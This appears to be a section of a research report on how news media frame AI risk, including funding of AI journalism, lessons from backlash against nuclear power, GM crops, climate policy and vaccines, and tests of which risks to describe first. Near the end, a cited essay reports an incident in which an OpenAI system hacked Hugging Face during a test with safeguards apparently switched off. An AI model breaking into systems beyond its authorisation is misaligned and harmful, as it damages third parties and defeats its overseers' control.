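Varying the source separately from the content is the most useful part of this design. If only the text varied, and support for regulation rose after people read a warning about job losses from a politician they like, a researcher could not tell whether the argument or the politician's name persuaded them. The abstract describes the design but gives no results, so it is not evidence that coverage raises or lowers support for regulation.

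*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a survey experiment in which support for AI depended partly on people's trust in the media and on their conversations with others. Fear and hope accounted for part of this effect. In another study it covers, people who understood less about AI were more easily swayed by negative framing. If this holds generally, frightening articles have the most effect on readers who are least able to judge whether they are exaggerated.

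### The metaphors in AI debates

Journalists also pick up the language of the people they quote. In a talk at Cambridge in August 2024, Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, presented an analysis of 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, academics, campaigners and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Stone calls his categories "narrative frames". They are families of metaphor, a narrower idea than the frames in Entman's account, and four of them dominated the sample:

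- Journey-race presents AI as a contest for a prize that everyone should want. Technology companies used this frame most consistently. Safety rules appear in it as checkpoints along the course, so nobody asks whether to run the race.
- Journey describes progress along a road without naming the destination. Civil servants favoured it, as when a Metropolitan Police director described the force as "on a journey".
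- War presents AI as a threat to something precious and calls for a common defence. Campaigners, academics and many legislators used it.
- Building speaks of foundations, blueprints and safety floors. It suggests planning and shared work, and political leaders often used it.

Stone argues that campaigners who use war metaphors without saying who the enemy is or what victory would mean end up helping the AI industry. Alarmed listeners look for an enemy that would justify a war, settle on a foreign state such as China, and then want their own country's companies to win the AI race.

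The chain is plausible, but Stone did not test it on listeners. A simpler explanation is that people hear about China because politicians and broadcasters, including Fox News, talk about it directly. The sample also came largely from speeches, committee hearings and social media comments, not news articles, and the talk did not report how often each frame appeared. The sample is therefore better evidence of how people in AI policy speak than of what the public reads. Reporters can still use the list of frames to notice assumptions they have picked up from others, for example by asking a company that says it must "win the race" what would be won and who would get it.

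### Why stories take the shape they do

Editors look for news that is recent, surprising and easy to picture. When a doctor gradually stops checking an AI system's suggestions, there is no obvious day to publish a story about it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related fields in 2020. The scholars felt that stories about AI tended to present it as either a miracle cure or a menace, and that modest accounts of everyday use got less coverage because they attracted less attention and advertising. These are the opinions of academics, who have their own reasons to want more nuanced coverage, but they fit the low count for over-reliance.

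A company announcement gives reporters a spokesperson, a demonstration and often a ready-made explanation. Reporters also depend on people who can answer quickly and with authority. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* cites decades of research finding that journalists regularly turned to official and elite sources, including for science and technology. These sources may have interests that articles don't disclose. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, criticised articles that presented a congressman as a model AI legislator without mentioning that he had traded shares in Alphabet and Microsoft.

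Incidents are the other common peg, as journalists call a reason to publish. Allaham and colleagues retrieved 2,724 articles on 529 cases in the AI Incident Database, about five for each case. But the database relies heavily on newspaper articles, so a harm that no reporter notices may never enter the record that researchers and officials consult. Reporters also investigate without waiting for an incident, and have helped expose the Dutch child benefits scandal and problems with COMPAS, an algorithm American courts used to predict reoffending. But such investigations take months, and few newsrooms can afford many of them.

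Someone other than the reporter often writes the headline. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that headlines about the May 2023 extinction statement implied that experts thought extinction might be near. She suggests that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long period. The statement gave no date or probability, so headlines that added urgency did not contradict it.

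### Who pays for AI journalism

Outside money now supports some AI reporting, which has led to a dispute. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, trains journalists and places them in newsrooms for nine months, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. In autumn 2025, NBC News published a Tarbell fellow's story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofit critics. Tani reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not the reporting itself. The Future of Life Institute, one of the critics in the story, helped fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure.

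Tarbell says that it never directs coverage and that fellows answer to their host newsroom. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. Tani found no case in which a funder had altered a story, but advised editors to think carefully before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

Most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety. Manifund's grants database entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists about $26 million since 2022, with 89 per cent from Coefficient Giving and less than 1 per cent from the Future of Life Institute. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million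 for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the first grant was $480,000 for an NPR video podcast.

AI companies spend money on the media too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits for American local newspapers. The funding was for using AI in newsrooms, which creates a less direct conflict of interest than paying the reporter who covers the donor. OpenAI went further in April 2026 and bought the technology talk show TBPN. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that the show would keep its editorial independence. A historian told Bond (2026), of NPR, that such outlets advance their owners' goals and audiences may take them less seriously if they look like public relations.

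Readers should therefore be able to see who paid for the reporting and whether the funder appears in the story, though none of this shows that a particular article is wrong. Anyone who briefs a reporter should disclose at the outset who funds them, because an opponent who reveals it later can make an accurate story look compromised.

### Briefing a reporter and writing the article

A reporter on deadline will use the facts that are easiest to get. For an AI incident or test, these should include which system was involved, who ran it, what it did, how often and under what conditions, and what nobody knows yet. It is also worth sending the reporter the original document and the name of someone independent who can assess it, though including a critic only to have an opposing view may create false balance.

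A statistic should be worded so that it stays true when someone shortens it. People will probably shorten "Existential risk appeared in 7 per cent of articles that reported a harm" to "7 per cent of AI articles", which is wrong. "About 3 per cent of AI articles mentioned existential risk" has no important qualifier to drop.

Uncertainty needs similar protection. Suppose that a laboratory has tested whether an AI system can break into a company's network. A cautious writer might produce:

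- "AI can now break into company networks. However, the researchers stress that the test used a simulated network with no one defending it."

An editor who needs to save a line will cut the second sentence. A sturdier version puts the limits inside the claim:

- "An AI system broke into a simulated, undefended company network in three of ten attempts."

It is hard to cut the mention of the simulation from this sentence without rewriting it. The figures are also more informative than "may" or "could", which headline writers tend to drop. If the result provides no evidence about real networks with working defences, that limitation belongs in its own short sentence near the top rather than in a paragraph of caveats at the end.

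Many newsrooms will not show a source the article before publication, but a reporter may agree to check a technical sentence or a quotation with the source. A source can also help by offering an accurate line short enough for a headline, such as "AI breaks into test network", and by saying which tempting version would be false.

Anyone who spots an error should write to the reporter quickly and then, if necessary, to the editor responsible for corrections. The message should quote the faulty sentence, supply a replacement, attach the evidence, and keep factual errors separate from complaints about emphasis, which editors can more easily refuse. OpenAI's complaint to NBC partly succeeded because it identified a missing fact that the newsroom could check. But NBC added the disclosure quietly, so anyone seeking a correction should also ask for a visible note and for changes to the headline and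 any social media posts that repeat the mistake.

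## What earlier technology debates show about backlash

Several older disputes have run long enough for researchers to trace where the backlash came from. Opponents of nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe objected to the technology itself. In American disputes over climate change and the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, much of the hostility was directed at the people who urged action and the rules they proposed. Nanotechnology is a useful comparison because experts predicted a backlash that hardly came, and a theory of backlash must also account for such cases.

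### Nuclear power

For about two decades, Americans heard about civilian nuclear power almost entirely as a story of progress. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani identified that frame and its later rivals in a 1989 study of television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns. *Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009) recounts how the framing changed. Presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon promoted nuclear energy as a source of growth and a way to win allies. In the mid-1970s, consumer advocates began to call the industry a powerful special interest, environmentalists proposed solar and wind power as another way to achieve energy independence, and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that nuclear plants were not cost-effective. Another frame, "runaway" technology, presented nuclear power as a monster beyond citizens' control.

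On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed no one, but it came less than two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a company that covers up a near-meltdown. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the accident took up 40 per cent of evening television news in the first week. The plant operator's spokesmen made matters worse by giving reassurances they later had to withdraw. One said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", but the federal regulator soon declared that a meltdown was possible.

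Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compares more than 40 polls from the nine months after the accident with earlier ones. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August as the story left the headlines. It disappeared in the autumn, when an official commission published its report on the accident, but was back to 12 points in January 1980.

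Answers to other poll questions barely changed. In October 1978, 64 per cent of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, and 67 per cent did so the week after the Three Mile Island accident. Most people had already turned against having a plant in their own community before the accident, by 56 to 35 per cent, and that figure did not change afterwards. Rosa notes in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* that no American company had ordered a reactor since 1978, the year before the accident. Three Mile Island made an existing decline more visible and probably faster.

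The longer record is harder to interpret, and Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who assembled decades of polls, has given two accounts of it. The article just mentioned describes broad support before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union in 1986. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa instead dates the growth of opposition to the early 1980s, links much of it to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and finds that Chernobyl had little effect. If the second account is right, fear of nuclear weapons caused some of the loss of support that people usually blame on reactors.

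Opposition to nuclear power weakened over time. Gallup (2019) found 49 per cent of Americans in favour and 49 per cent opposed. The American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) reports that support in another survey rose from 33 per cent in 2013 to 44 per cent in 2024.

### Whether coverage alone breeds opposition

The sociologist Allan Mazur concluded from cases like this one that public opposition to a risky technology rises and falls with the amount of reporting about it, regardless of its content. Sandman (1993) sets out the reasoning: merely mentioning a possible problem may make it seem more likely, even if experts would find the details of the article reassuring. If Mazur is right, a careful explanation of why a risk is small could leave readers more worried than no coverage would.

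The Harris figures fit Mazur's hypothesis well, since support for nuclear power recovered when coverage faded and dropped when the commission's report revived coverage. But the criticism in the report could also explain the drop, and the recovery could have occurred because people had time in the quiet months to learn that the accident had hurt nobody. Mazur's evidence was indirect, because he compared the volume of coverage with signs of public reaction such as the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, examined media content and public reactions to biotechnology in a single research design and found that the data did not support the hypothesis.

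Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes Mazur as writing that there was "considerable documentation" for the link between media coverage and opposition. There is evidence that the two often move together, but a frightening event can cause both. This evidence gives writers little reason to keep quiet about a risk for fear of stirring people up.

### GM crops in Europe

European shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes, which was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. Later that year American soya reached European ports with GM and conventional beans mixed together. Monsanto had designed the GM variety to survive the company's own weedkiller, which benefited farmers and Monsanto but didn't improve the soya for shoppers. The mixed soya went into hundreds of processed foods without a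 label.

Genetically modified (GM) food came to Britain at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, later judged the experiments flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein foods" and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients. In June 1999 a group of European governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no new GM crop or food until 2004.

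Claire Marris and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in five European countries at about this time. Participants asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit from it, who had decided to introduce it and why nobody had told them. They rarely demanded proof of zero risk. Results from Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, are consistent with this, since Europeans who opposed GM food continued to support medical uses of genetic engineering. The lack of a clear benefit therefore explains much of the opposition, but it doesn't explain what happened to the purée. Shoppers could see that it was cheaper, and the lower price did not protect it once the wider dispute began.

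The British government tried to settle the argument by holding a national debate, *GM Nation?*, in the summer of 2003. Organisers and local groups held more than 600 meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Some 86 per cent of respondents said they would not be happy to eat GM food, and more than half never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Critics objected that participants had selected themselves, which favoured people with strong views over those who were indifferent.

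The organisers had foreseen this and had also recruited 77 people with no history of activism for discussion groups. These people were less hostile at first but grew more doubtful as they learned more, which the organisers took as a sign that the wider public would too. Academics who evaluated the debate thought 77 people were too few to support that conclusion. In their own survey of about 1,400 people, 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The questions were not identical, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 36 and 86 per cent. Britain had a group of committed opponents and many people who were unconvinced either way, and the open invitation to speak mostly drew the opponents.

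### Climate change in the United States

Environmental protection used to have support in both American parties. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, which summarises part of a historical report by Jeffrey Heninger, shows how recently that changed. In the 1970s Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment, and by the end of the 1980s that gap had closed. On similar questions from Gallup, the gap was 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

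Heninger's report, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, traces the partisan split over environmentalism to a series of alliances. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings in the 1980s against cuts to climate research, and environmental groups and climate scientists grew close to him and his party. In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition to oppose climate policy. They found partners in conservative think tanks, most of which still had no public position on climate change in the early 1990s. President Clinton proposed an energy tax in 1993, added many exemptions for particular industries and then abandoned it. Republicans who had campaigned against the tax won the House of Representatives the following year.

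The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 sharpened the partisan divide over climate change. The Senate had already voted unanimously to oppose any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. Vice-President Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks, and the resulting treaty set limits only for rich countries. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it. Surveys before and after the American debate found almost no change in overall opinion, because strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position while strong Republicans had moved away.

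#### Who sent the signals

Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans came to doubt climate science partly in reaction to Democrats, in addition to the usual explanation that industry and think tanks taught them to doubt it. People take cues from politicians they dislike as well as from those they trust, so a message can put off one party's voters simply because the other party's leaders deliver it.

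Merkley and Stecula built a measure of climate scepticism from nearly 200 opinion polls, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They used software to count signals from each party in news coverage over the same period. Scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after Democratic politicians became more prominent in climate news. Merkley and Stecula then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science gave more sceptical answers.

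*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, their summary for a general audience published by the Breakthrough Institute, reports how often each party appeared in climate news. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of all news stories about climate change, and between 90 and 100 per cent of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans' share fell to under 10 per cent of stories in the later years, and their messages were mixed. While George W. Bush was president, fewer than a fifth of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. In 2007, the year after Al Gore released the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of those on Fox News, so a Republican viewer could easily have concluded that climate change was his issue.

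The experiment shows that such a reaction can happen, at least among paid survey participants, but not how much of 20 years of polarisation it explains. The timing in the polls is suggestive, but a new climate bill could prompt both speeches by Democrats and a campaign by its opponents in the same month, and voters might be responding to the campaign. A count of news stories also misses what people heard on talk radio or from friends. In Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, the climate campaigner George Marshall replies that oil companies and libertarian think tanks did "a damned good job" of supplying arguments for denial. He adds that, on a contested issue, a confident performer with a good story will always persuade more people than a nervous scientist with caveats.

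These accounts are easier to combine than their advocates suggest. Industry and the think tanks supplied reasons to doubt climate change, and the prominence of Democrats gave Republican voters a motive to accept them. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides evidence that politicians in general matter. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to what they believed about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, the pattern should be the same for both subjects. The difference is consistent with the influence of politicians, who argued constantly about climate change but seldom about evolution.

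The tone of warnings about climate change may have contributed to the backlash. Nisbet describes how the trailer for Gore's film promised "the most terrifying film you will ever see", and its poster showed a hurricane rising from a smokestack. Scientists were much surer that people were warming the planet than about its link to any particular hurricane or flood, so opponents could attack these examples as alarmism and seem to have refuted the whole case. Nisbet also thinks that Democrats who accused the Bush administration of a "war on science" roused their own side and alienated Republicans further. These are an experienced scholar's interpretations, which Nisbet did not test in an experiment.

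### Two vaccines

The legal scholar Dan Kahan found something close to a natural experiment in the vaccines for hepatitis B and HPV, two viruses that can spread through sex and can cause cancer. In the 1990s American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and most states later required it for school or day care. Few parents objected, and coverage passed 90 per cent.

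Regulators approved Merck's HPV vaccine in June 2006, at first only for girls and women, and the company soon funded a campaign for states to require it for schoolgirls. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered such a requirement. Conservative groups protested that it intruded on parents and might encourage sex, critics on all sides pointed to Merck's political donations, and the Texas legislature overturned the order within months. Legislators introduced similar bills in about half the states, but only Virginia and the District of Columbia adopted a requirement at the time.

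In a 2013 article in *Science*, Kahan argued that the difference came from how parents first heard about the two vaccines. They learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen and probably trusted, but about the HPV vaccine from television, which presented it as a fight between familiar political enemies. An earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues, with more than 1,500 Americans, supports part of this. People who read balanced arguments about the HPV vaccine divided along cultural lines, with traditionalists more worried than egalitarians. The division widened when each argument came from an advocate who seemed to share the values people expected of that side, and shrank when the researchers swapped the advocates.

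The comparison is imperfect because doctors give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, whereas they give the HPV vaccine to children of 11 or 12, when parents are far more likely to think about sex. The HPV vaccine, which was new, was also expensive. Kahan's explanation does fit the British experience. Britain offered the HPV vaccine through schools from 2008, without a mandate or a party quarrel, and more than 80 per cent of eligible girls took it in the early years. But Japan's experience suggests that politics is not the only explanation. News reports of girls with chronic pain led the Japanese government to stop recommending the vaccine in 2013, and uptake fell from about 70 per cent to below 1 per cent without party leaders playing a part.

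The backlash against the HPV vaccine combined both kinds. Some parents rejected the technology itself by refusing the injection. The American dispute also resembled the one over climate change, because opponents directed much of their anger at a proposed rule and at the company and politicians behind it.

### Nanotechnology, where the backlash stayed small

In the early 2000s many scientists and officials had good reason to expect a public backlash against nanotechnology (the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre) like the one against genetically modified (GM) crops. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium. Michael Crichton published a thriller about swarms of tiny machines that kill people, and newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about "grey goo", a scenario in which such machines consume the planet. The science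 was hard to understand, and companies were already putting invisible particles into sunscreen and socks.

In 2009, Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys on nanotechnology from North America, Europe and Japan. More than half of respondents knew little or nothing about it. About 44 per cent were unsure whether it would bring more benefit or harm, but among those with a view, people who expected more benefit outnumbered those who expected more harm by three to one. The people who knew least were not the most afraid, which contradicts the common belief that the public fears what it does not understand.

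In 2006, around 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles, and media coverage faded. Opposition to nanotechnology was most determined in France, where protesters disrupted a series of official public debates in 2009 and 2010. No consumer boycott or political party campaign followed.

Officials who remembered the GM dispute commissioned expert reviews and public discussions of nanotechnology early, which may have helped keep the public calm. But most people never heard enough about nanotechnology to need reassurance, and their calm may have been less secure than it seemed. When Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,850 Americans a short, balanced description of its risks and benefits, people who had previously differed little split along cultural lines.

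### Testing the explanations

The table compares the five cases against the most common explanations of backlash. The entries are judgements about what was prominent in each dispute, and several simplify a complicated record.

| Proposed cause | Nuclear power (US) | GM crops (Europe) | Climate change (US) | HPV vaccine (US) | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread or unfamiliarity | Both strong | Mostly unfamiliarity | Weak for most people | Some fear of side effects | Very unfamiliar, little dread |
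| Distrust of institutions | Strong | Strong | Divided by party | Directed at Merck | Weak |
| No visible gain for ordinary people | Partly | Yes, except for cheap purée | Costs now, gains later | No, it prevents cancer | No |
| Party cues | Weak at first | Weak | Very strong | Strong | Almost none |
| Compulsion | Plants imposed on communities | Unlabelled food | Taxes and emission limits | School mandates | None |
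| Visible accident | Yes | No, but BSE came first | No single event | No | A false alarm |

#### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic did the classic work on why people fear some hazards more than the death toll seems to justify. In a 1987 article in *Science*, he described studies in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. The ratings clustered into two main factors. "Dread risk" combines dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

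Slovic's factors explain well why a reactor frightens people more than a car does, but they are less good at predicting backlash. Nanotechnology should have scored high on unknown risk, yet the public showed little concern. Climate change mostly fails to inspire dread, yet Americans have fought over it for 30 years. The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines would score much alike on Slovic's factors, yet the public reacted to them differently. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has also objected that the factors fit so well because researchers averaged the ratings across people. The factors explain much less of why one person is more afraid than another.

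#### Distrust and the question of who gains

Distrust of institutions explains the backlashes against technology better than lack of knowledge does. For *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, Levi and Holder (1988) surveyed 289 students at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power knew equally many facts about it, but they differed in whether they believed what government and industry told them and whether they trusted officials to protect the public. The study is small and students are not typical of the public, but people in the European focus groups on GM food often made similar complaints. In both disputes, people could remember officials or companies giving assurances that turned out to be wrong.

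Distrust explains less about the backlash over climate change, because it leaves open why Republicans came to distrust scientists whom Democrats still believed. Party cues seem to be the reason. Similarly, who benefits helps explain opposition to GM crops but explains almost nothing about opposition to the HPV vaccine, since the vaccinated child was also the person protected.

#### Party cues and mandates

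Party cues were prominent in the climate and HPV disputes but largely missing from the others at their height. Opinion on nuclear power has since divided by party. In Gallup's 2019 poll, 65 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats favoured it. Republicans are more supportive than Democrats of this low-carbon technology, even though they are less worried about carbon emissions. This suggests that the parties' views on nuclear power don't simply follow from how seriously they take the climate risk.

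Most states required the hepatitis B vaccine before HPV became a controversy, and that requirement stayed out of party politics, so mandates alone do not explain the HPV backlash. The difference was in how the requirements were introduced. Health officials added hepatitis B to a familiar list with little publicity, while a company and a governor pushed the HPV requirement into national politics in the vaccine's first year. The drawback of the quiet approach is that it worked partly by keeping the decision out of public view, which is what people who resented unlabelled soya had complained about.

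#### Visible accidents

A technology can face a backlash without an accident, as GM crops did, and an accident doesn't always cause one, as the limited harm Magic Nano did to nanotechnology shows. The scale of the damage doesn't predict the reaction either. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* points out that earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people and attracted far less attention. By the time of Three Mile Island, a film, an energy debate and several years of argument about the industry's honesty had made the public ready to pay attention.

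The cases suggest that the two kinds of backlash have different causes. Resistance to technologies repeatedly involves distrust, a sense of having had no choice and the absence of any obvious benefit, while rejection of warnings repeatedly involves party cues. Five cases are too few to establish this, especially as scholars wrote about four of them because they were dramatic. Hundreds of other technologies were introduced in the same decades without a national dispute, and some of them surely also had untrustworthy makers and few visible benefits.

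### How far the comparisons with AI hold

Writers on AI safety have used Three Mile Island mainly to study "warning shots", meaning accidents that do serious damage without being catastrophic. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* concludes that a warning shot could quickly build public support for regulation, especially if films and news reports had already made the danger familiar and people distrusted the companies. It acknowledges that one case is weak evidence, that a reactor meltdown is easier to picture than an AI system with the wrong goals, and that American politics is more partisan now than in 1979.

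In the polls, about half of the shift against nuclear power had disappeared within nine months. According to the essay, the reforms of the nuclear regulator achieved little, and the industry's own safety efforts did more. Anyone who expects an accident to settle the argument over AI should therefore have a workable proposal ready beforehand, because public alarm may fade before a legislature passes it.

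*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, is more sceptical that crises lead to policy. It argues that the shock of hurricanes and floods did not produce climate policy in proportion to the problem, because opponents offered another interpretation and the news moved on. The essay describes the same pattern after an incident in summer 2026 in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many people read the incident as a warning shot, but others soon replied that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off.

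The campaigner also lists where the climate comparison fails. Billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so regulators have fewer parties to deal with. AI researchers lack the kind of consensus that climate scientists spent decades establishing. Many people also hope that AI will cure cancer, which nobody claimed fossil fuels would do. AI's benefits also distinguish it from GM soya, because people can see what a chatbot does for them. These benefits may not prevent a backlash, since someone can enjoy using a product at home and still fear that it will take their job, and residents who fight a data centre may get only noise and higher bills from it.

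#### Whether AI must follow climate change into party politics

Heninger draws the most direct lesson from climate change, arguing that environmentalists could have avoided the partisan split by courting rising Republicans as well as Democrats. He advises the AI safety movement to seek allies in both parties and stay out of unrelated disputes. According to the essay on Three Mile Island, a small movement needs allies, but joining forces with groups that campaign against algorithmic bias, for example, could make it look left-wing.

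*A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds little support for the claim that environmentalists missed such an opportunity. It argues that the report neither specifies what they should have done nor shows that it would have worked, and that the report seems to assume they could have conjured up "a Republican Al Gore". Its rival explanation is that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, that each side was strong enough to win over a party, and that the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

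Polarisation over climate change was not inevitable, judging by a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies that AI Impacts uses. The gap between left and right on the issue was almost twice as large in the United States as anywhere else. Seven countries had no significant gap, including France and South Korea, whose politics are otherwise bitterly divided. The other ten, including the United States, did have one, so the survey does not support the claim, sometimes made by people who object to the comparison with AI, that climate change is a bipartisan issue in most countries.

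The same survey also fits poorly with Heninger's explanation. The seven countries without a gap were Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. All except Britain import nearly all of their oil and gas, so they have no large domestic industry with a reason to get a political party to defend it. The United States is among the world's biggest producers of both. This is the pattern to expect if the critique is right about the conflict of interests, although the survey was not designed to test that and Britain, with its North Sea oil, does not fit.

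Why Americans split over climate change matters for AI. If alliances and messengers caused the split, people who warn about AI can reduce the risk of a similar one by choosing theirs carefully. If a clash of interests caused it, the conflict over AI will start when a proposed rule would cost companies a lot of money, and the companies with the most to lose are again concentrated in the United States. Careful communicators could then delay or reduce the split, but a party that wanted the industry's support would still have a reason to oppose them.

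## Choosing which risks to describe first

Many people read only the headline and first few lines of an article, so the risk a writer puts first may be the only one they read about. People who warn about AI disagree about whether to start with human extinction or a harm AI is already causing. Tests by several groups since 2024 mostly favour opening with something concrete, especially something that has already happened. But many of these tests measured which message people liked best, which is poor evidence of which one changes their minds.

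### The argument over where to start

One argument for leading with existential risk is its scale. A scientist who believes that AI could kill everyone but writes only about biased hiring software leaves out what they consider most important. Readers also need to hear about the most severe risks to understand why some proposed laws cover only the most capable models, since a small, cheap system can discriminate against job applicants as effectively as a large one. The 2023 extinction statement also showed that a blunt warning could make news around the world.

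Critics who consider extinction a distraction, including the editors of Nature in 2023, would rather start with harms AI is causing now. Others take extinction seriously but doubt that talking about it moves the public. Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for this: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Some of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise people on AI.

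Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had been talking to a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement.

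### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 paid online participants. All were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines and opening lines about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

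People who read about catastrophe became more convinced that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not become less convinced that AI could cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment that belief grew by 0.18 points. In the third, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever its members had read.

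One result in the second experiment did match what the distraction critics would predict. When Hoes and Gilardi asked how significant the impact of immediate harms would be if they occurred, people who had read about catastrophe rated it 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

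A small distraction effect is still possible. The experiments also measured people's opinions straight after they read a few headlines, while the critics also worry about officials' time, research money and newspaper space. A minister could spend a year on extinction and neglect fraud even if voters still cared about both. For writers, the experiments suggest only that mentioning extinction is unlikely to make readers stop caring about immediate harms.

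### Favourite messages

Trippenbach and colleagues compared risks directly in an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

In the survey, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. In separate focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore not be the best theme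 for mobilising people.

The survey ranks themes against each other, so one has to come last however persuasive it is. Existential risk could have come last if all 18 messages were persuasive and its three were slightly less so, or if none of the 18 persuaded anybody. The survey didn't measure whether respondents changed their opinions or later signed a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could lower a theme's score a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, respondents chose the theme's messages as the best about as often as the worst.

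#### Why the most compelling message may not persuade

Campaigns often test messages by asking people which they find convincing. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both how persuasive people rated each message and how much it persuaded them. The higher-rated message was also the more effective one in only 58 per cent of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

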